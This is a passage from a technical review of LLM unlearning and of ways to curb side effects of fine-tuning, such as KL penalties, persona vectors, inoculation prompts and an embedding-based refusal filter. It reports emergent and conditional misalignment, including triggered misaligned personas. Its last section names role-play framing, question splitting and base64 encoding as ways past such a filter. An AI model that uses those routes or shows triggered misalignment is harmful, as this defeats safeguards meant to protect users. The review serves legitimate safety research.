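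On LLaVA this worked almost perfectly, so the knowledge needed for the probes can be separated from the harmful knowledge in that model. You et al. also varied the weight on the retain term while keeping the set the same. Probe quality was 3.24 with a weight of 200 and 7.07 with a weight of 600, with no harmful answers in either case. At 1,800, quality rose to 7.26, but 67% of unsafe requests succeeded again. A weak retain penalty can therefore lower probe quality by itself. But it can't fully explain the low scores, because plain RMU also had a retain weight of 600 and scored 1.47.

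Missing coverage could still matter, since school science questions contain few step-by-step household instructions. Adding harmless instructions to the retain set, and changing nothing else, would test this. You et al. didn't run that test, though the masked answers in SPAR serve a similar purpose.

On Qwen, SPAR preserved quality but raised the rate of harmful answers from 17.0% before unlearning to 80.3%. You and colleagues suggest that Qwen's smaller internal vectors, with 2,048 numbers instead of 4,096, don't separate structure from content well enough, and that SPAR wrongly treated the model's habit of refusing as a general pattern. When they switched off the removal of main directions, the rate fell to 18.7%. That is still above the original 17.0%, so by this measure the model had forgotten nothing, although they take the result as a sign that forgetting still works without that step.

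### One prompt with both kinds of question

The probes for knowledge holes contain no target questions, whereas the RA² tests put a hazardous question before a harmless one. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such mixed prompts, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. A method can do well on separate questions by learning to tell the two sets apart, which is harder when a user combines both kinds in one prompt.

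They joined pairs of TOFU questions, the first about an author to be forgotten and the second about one to be retained. In their example, a model retrained without the forget set behaved as desired, making up an answer about the first author and naming the second correctly. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, answered both in the example but tended to refuse both over the whole test. Pairing the questions sharply lowered retain scores for these two methods. Gradient ascent's answers were about as good for paired questions as for single ones, but they were worse to begin with.

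Missing coverage is the most likely cause. Both failing methods did well when the retain question came alone, so they hadn't removed the answer, and the retrained model shows that the two authors can be separated. But if the developer added paired questions to the retain set, a KL penalty on the full reply would also preserve the answer about the forgotten author, because the reference model can answer both questions. The developer would have to write a reply that leaves out that answer, or apply the penalty only to the answer about the retained author.

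The retrained model isn't a perfect standard either. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that one still answered many of TOFU's forget questions correctly. It had never seen them, but could apparently infer some answers from similar retained examples. Removing those answers too may require damaging what the model learned from the retain set, which makes this a case of inseparable knowledge.

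*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to four benchmarks, with 400 paired questions for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter. Performance again fell sharply on mixed prompts, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. The paper also points to questions that don't clearly belong with either the material to forget or the material to retain. Botox treats migraines, but it is made from botulinum toxin, which could be used as a weapon. If a model has to forget bioweapons, the choice of anchors can't settle whether it should still answer a question about Botox and migraines, so somebody must decide.

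### When one word is enough

A retain question can also contain a word from the forget set without asking about it, as in the letter puzzle about "Challenger". Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biosecurity forget set. The original model generally did better on the changed questions, perhaps because the new option was easy to rule out. But the RMU model's accuracy dropped by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with added adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category.

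*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may learn to produce RMU's random target in response to individual words, and then also produce it when one of those words appears in a harmless question. Dang and colleagues argue that methods such as NPO have a similar effect, because they also raise the loss on forget text.

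Their remedy needs no new examples. During training, they add small random numbers to the internal vectors that the retain questions produce, while the retain loss still asks for the original behaviour. If J measures how strongly the output responds to a change ε in the internal vector, then

change in output ≈ J × ε.

Suppose a stray forget word shifts the vector by 0.5. The output moves by 2 if J = 4, but by only 0.5 if J = 1. Training with noise favours a small J. Dang and colleagues report that training with noise made several unlearning methods much more robust without reducing forgetting or ordinary retain scores.

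The result makes inseparability unlikely for these questions, but it doesn't distinguish between coverage and penalty as explanations. The retain texts stayed the same, but the noise made each one represent many nearby internal vectors, including some in directions that no combination of anchors reaches, like the third direction in the linear example. The theory also treats the effect of a forget word as small random noise, which fits poorly with the idea of a trigger that pushes the model towards one particular vector. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) works on the forget text instead, learning which of its words should receive the forgetting update.

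### Predicting damage before training

All of these tests require a model that has already undergone unlearning. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tried to predict the damage beforehand. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They ran unlearning on each of the 100 sets, with two models and three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

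They measured damage on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. They used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For one combination, Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Layer | Perplexity after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
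| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

On average, damage fell from layer to layer with every model and algorithm, but it extended beyond the topic. Gradient ascent had no retain term here, so its result shows how damage spreads without one. Because there was no anchor set, neither coverage nor the penalty's weight can explain the damage. NPO and UNDIAL did much less damage and raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

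Inputs can differ from the set in language as well as topic. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) removed knowledge in one language and then tested the model in others. Scores on retained facts could fall in the language used for unlearning, but changed little in the others. Some inputs were therefore unharmed even though unlearning used no data in their language.

To predict the damage, Su and colleagues did not use the forget set alone. They described each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set by 80 features, such as text length, variety of words and the distance between the sets' average embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Three standard regression methods then predicted

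ρ = ln(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

A ρ of 0 means that nothing leaked, and 1 means that performance degraded as much on the evaluation set as on the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics. The leakage looks smaller when measured by accuracy, which falls by 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics, or 39% and 31% of the fall on the forget set. A method that predicts ρ well may therefore not predict how many answers the model will lose.

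Su and colleagues used nine topics to train and test the predictors, leaving out one topic at a time, and kept a tenth for a final test. The best of the three methods explained between 53% and 87% of the variation on the topics left out, and between 58% and 89% on the tenth. These figures are optimistic because they use whichever method turned out best. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the method that did best on the nine topics explained only 50% of the variation on the tenth.

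The ranking matters more than the exact values for choosing what to test first, but the paper's rank correlations are inconsistent. They are 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A later comparison on Llama, apparently with the same procedure, gives 0.59 for UNDIAL, 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Predictions based only on simple comparisons of average embeddings, such as the distance between them, had correlations of 0.60, 0.43 and 0.35 for the same three methods, so most of the predictive power for UNDIAL comes from closeness in meaning.

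Closeness to the forget set could predict damage either because nearby texts lack anchors or because the model can't separate them from that set. Su and colleagues suggest adding retain data around the topics the predictor marks as vulnerable, but they didn't try it. A trial could put half of the vulnerable passages in the retain set, unlearn again and score the other half. If those scores recovered while the forget set stayed forgotten, missing coverage would be the better explanation. If the scores didn't recover, a developer could raise the retain weight before concluding that the knowledge can't be separated.

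## Can side effects be limited without a separate anchor set?

Collecting anchors takes work, and a developer may not know which inputs the anchors should cover. Several methods use only the fine-tuning data, a description of the unwanted behaviour, or a filter outside the model instead, but each still depends on data or knowledge that somebody has to supply.

### KL on the fine-tuning inputs

Kaczér and colleagues, who tested interleaving against emergent misalignment, also tried a KL penalty without extra examples. It compares the model with the original on the fine-tuning examples themselves:

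minimise (task loss) + λ × (KL from the original model on the same examples).

With LoRA this doesn't require a second copy of the model, because switching off the adapter restores the original. The table shows the effect of λ on Qwen2.5-7B. "General" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions. "Narrow" is the share of harmful answers to held-out questions like those in the training data. The study treats the narrow behaviour as the task, so a good method keeps that share high.

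| λ | Medical: general | Medical: narrow | Code: general | Code: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.04% | 7.46% |

On the insecure-code data, a penalty weight of 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. No weight did as well on the medical data. There, a weight of 0.1, the setting in the main comparison, removed almost all of the general misalignment but also nearly a third of the narrow behaviour. The true loss of narrow behaviour is larger, because incoherent answers don't count as harmful and the penalty made many more answers coherent. Among coherent medical answers, the harmful share fell from 76% to 37%.

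This penalty has to compete with the task because both act on the same words. Take one position in a training answer, and let u be the probabilities that the training data call for and p those of the original model. If the model could fit this position on its own, the best compromise would be

q = (u + λp) / (1 + λ).

If the training answer is "Yes" and the original model gives it a probability of 5%, the optimal probability for the fine-tuned model is 91% at λ = 0.1, 78% at λ = 0.3 and 53% at λ = 1. It reaches 100% only when λ is zero. A separate anchor set avoids this conflict because the task loss doesn't include the anchor examples. The model can in principle learn the task completely while keeping a KL of zero on the anchor set, although the shared weights may make that difficult.

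Kaczér and colleagues tested the conflict with an arithmetic task that changes the meaning of the operators. In its first altered tier, plus and times are swapped, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this tier, but fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0%. The two harder tiers showed the same pattern. The formula doesn't fully explain this, since a weight of 0.1 should still allow 91% probability on a changed word. Errors multiply over a long answer, and the effective weight may also have been higher than 0.1, for example if the training code sums the KL over an answer's words but averages the task loss.

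The penalty doesn't block all new learning. On the questions in Faroese, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much it would hinder real tasks.

A penalty on medical questions also reduces misalignment on general ones. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the broadly misaligned solution differs more from the original model than the narrow one does, even on medical questions, so the penalty is larger for the broad solution. Li and colleagues found the most harm on prompts whose internal vectors are close to those of the training data. Limiting the change on the training data may therefore also limit it on those prompts, though Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, not this penalty.

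The method can't favour one rule over another when both give the same answers on every training input. In Azarbal and colleagues' GCD experiment, for example, KL on the training inputs couldn't favour checking claims over always agreeing, because the two rules differ only on false claims and the training data contain none.

### A penalty that fades

Applying the penalty early and then removing it can ease the conflict with the task. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) call this liminal training in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They used it against subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text even though the text seems unrelated to the trait.

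In one experiment, Yanagisawa and colleagues gave the teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it write worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. They removed solutions that were wrong or mentioned the animal, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. They measured preference for the animal with 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?"

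Training lasted three passes through the data. If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the weight on the KL was

λ = 1 up to t = 1/3, and λ = 1.5 × (1 − t) after that.

It was therefore 0.5 at the end of the second pass and zero at the end of the third. Across five models, plain fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.32 percentage points, compared with 0.85 for liminal training. Maths accuracy rose by 23.0 points with plain fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training. The difference varied between models, and Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty.

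They also trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions in French, then tested it in English. Here the unwanted trait, answering in French, is visible in the data, and the aim is for the model to learn only the maths.

| When the penalty applies | Answers in French, averaged over training | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Throughout, at full weight | 4.3% | 38.2% |
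| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading (liminal training) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The early schedules preserved much more of the maths performance than a constant penalty did. The comparison with the late schedule is less fair, because the French column averages over all of training, including two passes before the late penalty began. This averaging could also hide a rise in the trait near the end of liminal training, when the penalty is weakest.

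At the end of training λ is zero, so nothing in the objective discourages the side effect. The method works only if the model stays near the solution it found under the penalty. That may not hold for emergent misalignment, which returned when Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed their KL term and kept training. Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably transmit misalignment subliminally, so they have no result for it. They also don't know why early penalties work.

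The method needs no anchors, but choosing the weight and schedule required measuring the trait. A developer can't do that without knowing which trait the data carry.

### Why two studies rank KL differently

Azarbal and colleagues found that a KL penalty was among the best of seven methods and saw no benefit from simply mixing in their anchor data. Kaczér and colleagues preferred interleaving and found that the KL penalty had substantial drawbacks. The two studies didn't compare the same things.

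| | Azarbal and colleagues | Kaczér and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for the KL penalty | About 300 separate anchors | The fine-tuning examples |
| Examples mixed into the data | The same anchors, unselected | About 270 general chat examples, random or selected by score |
| Source of the mixed-in answers | A preference dataset | A mostly synthetic dataset or the original model |
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B |

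Kaczér and colleagues never measured KL on a separate anchor set, so their results on lost learning are weak evidence about the penalty that worked well for Azarbal and colleagues.

The source of the answers matters too. If the original model writes an anchor's answer, each word is a random draw from its probabilities p. The average cross-entropy of the new model q on such draws is

−Σ p(w) · ln q(w) = KL(p ‖ q) − Σ p(w) · ln p(w).

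The last term doesn't depend on the new model, so on average both losses push the weights in the same direction. For example, with p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.8, 0.2), the cross-entropy is 0.362, which is the KL of 0.037 plus a constant 0.325. Mixing in the model's own answers is therefore a noisier form of the KL penalty, because it uses one sampled word at each position instead of the full list of probabilities.

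This equality fails when the answers don't come from the original model, as was the case for Azarbal and colleagues. One of them thinks this is probably why KL beat mixing, and says that a rerun with the original model's answers would be valuable.

A fuller experiment would use one model, one set of bad medical advice and equal numbers of anchors, and vary three choices independently:

- random anchors or anchors selected by the score of Kaczér and colleagues
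- answers from a dataset or from the original model
- cross-entropy or KL as the anchor loss

That makes eight versions, and a ninth would apply KL to the fine-tuning inputs. Each version needs a range of weights and several training runs. A fair comparison looks at general misalignment at an equal level of narrow learning, such as 50% harmful medical answers, because a method can avoid side effects by preventing the model from learning anything.

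If cross-entropy and KL perform equally well with the original model's answers, the source of the answers explains why mixing failed for Azarbal and colleagues. If KL preserves the narrow behaviour when applied to anchors but suppresses it when applied to the fine-tuning inputs, the choice of inputs explains the drawbacks of KL in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Turner, Soligo and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation, since their KL penalty on rewritten examples from other domains preserved the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment.

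### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Another approach is to add the unwanted trait artificially during training, then remove it. A persona vector does this by changing the model's activations. To make one for "evil", Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer questions once under an evil system prompt and once under a helpful one. They kept the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect, averaged the activations for each group of answers, and subtracted the helpful average from the evil one. During fine-tuning, they added a multiple α of this difference to one layer's activations.

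The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when the developer adds the vector during training, the model doesn't need to move in that direction itself. Suppose the model fits the harmful training answers best when its internal vector has moved 5 units towards "evil". Plain fine-tuning would teach the model to move all 5. If the developer adds 5 units during training, the weights don't need to add any, and the model returns to zero when the developer removes the added vector. If the developer adds only 2, the model still learns the other 3.

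*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with words, by changing the training prompts to ask openly for the bad behaviour. If the training data contains code that cheats on tests, for example, the prompt requests a program that works only on the given test cases. Because the prompt already asks for the cheating, the model is less likely to learn to cheat without being asked. In four settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted abilities. The prompts that drew out the behaviour most strongly before fine-tuning tended to work best, so developers can use this to choose among candidates.

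Kaczér and colleagues used a system prompt calling the model an evil, malicious assistant. These are their results for the 7B model, with general misalignment first and narrow misalignment second.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | Persona vector (α = 5) | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% / 51.60% | 0.08% / 51.28% | 1.92% / 53.17% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% / 22.73% | 1.00% / 3.93% | 16.46% / 18.07% |
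| Medical advice | 19.75% / 51.73% | 0.17% / 29.67% | 9.75% / 52.47% |
| Security advice | 26.25% / 16.83% | 1.75% / 6.17% | 17.88% / 14.67% |

The persona vector almost eliminated general misalignment, but on the advice data it also removed much of the narrow behaviour. This makes sense if general misalignment and the narrow behaviour both depend on the same "evil" direction. A weaker vector (α = 1) did better on medical advice, with 2.50% general and 52.57% narrow misalignment, but after training on code it made 55% of the general answers incoherent. Inoculation was much less effective on this model. On the 32B model, it cut general misalignment after medical training from 35.42% to 5.79%, and narrow misalignment from 64.33% to 44.59%.

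Neither method harmed the altered-arithmetic task, but steering failed under reinforcement learning. A 3B model started at 66.3% on maths problems and reached 90.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 91.0% with inoculation prompting. With a persona vector, it ended at 66.0% for α = 1 and 38.3% for α = 5. Steering probably failed because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, whereas in supervised fine-tuning they are fixed in advance. If steering spoils the model's answers, few earn a reward and the model has little to learn from.

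Both methods replace anchors with a description of the side effect. The questions used to build a persona vector don't have to cover everything users might ask, but the developer has to know which trait to extract. Like anchors scored with misaligned models, an "evil" vector is unlikely to help with other kinds of side effect.

Inoculation also depends on the model separating prompts that contain the instruction from prompts that don't. *Conditional misalignment* shows that this separation can be unreliable. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the format of those 90 examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt at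 test time, seven of ten inoculated models gave the name in at most 1% of replies. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and it was also substantial when the models were told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Training a model on its own answers can reduce side effects. GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt, training on either its own answers or another model's. When that prompt was present at test time, 11.6% of its replies to general questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Training on its own answers also left no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts, but Qwen3-32B did not benefit reliably.

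### Filtering outside the model

In unlearning, a developer can leave the model's weights unchanged and block forbidden questions before they reach it, as Bae and colleagues do with CURaTE.

1. Turn each request to forget something into an embedding and store it.
2. Turn each incoming prompt into an embedding and find the most similar stored request.
3. If the cosine similarity reaches a threshold, return a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise pass the prompt to the unchanged model.

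Adding a set of requests took 0.04 seconds in one benchmark, compared with 3 to 5.5 minutes for methods that train the weights. After the last round on TOFU, the word-overlap score fell from 0.509 to 0.043 on the material to be forgotten, but only from 0.973 to 0.961 on the retain set.

The model's knowledge can't deteriorate, so the side effect is that the filter refuses some harmless questions. The filter is most likely to do this when a question resembles a stored request. On TruthfulQA, the score for such questions fell from 0.701 to 0.593, while the score on general common-sense questions fell only from 0.826 to 0.815.

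The filter learns from examples which questions to treat as equivalent. Bae and colleagues took 6,000 questions from Natural Questions, a public collection, and had a language model write a paraphrase of each, plus look-alikes with different answers. In an invented example, a paraphrase of "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" would be "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?", and a look-alike would be "When did the Eiffel Tower last close?" Training pulls the embeddings of paraphrases together and pushes look-alikes apart until their cosine distance is at least 0.5.

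This comparison across four benchmarks shows that the look-alikes serve the purpose of an anchor set. Precision is the share of refused questions that the filter should have refused, and recall is the share of forbidden questions that it refused.

| Training of the filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 94% |
| Paraphrases and random other questions | 58% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrases and look-alikes | 90% | 93% |

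Training with random questions was worse than no training, probably because they are so easy to tell apart that the filter never learns finer distinctions. Look-alikes resemble the neighbour sets of earlier unlearning methods, except that one collection serves every later request. But the test may overstate their benefit, because its look-alike questions were written from nearly the same instructions as the training ones.

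Finding the best threshold also takes data, in the form of labelled examples of what to refuse and what to answer. Bae and colleagues used 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0.8 on the other two, though a fixed 0.8 worked reasonably well on all four.

Because the knowledge is still in the model, anyone who gets past the filter can reach it. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter caught 78% of forbidden questions framed as role-play but only 41% of those split into pieces. Encoding a question in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, hides most of the meaning the filter relies on. Such a filter also needs a list of what to block, so it offers little protection against emergent misalignment, where nobody knows beforehand which questions will produce harmful answers.
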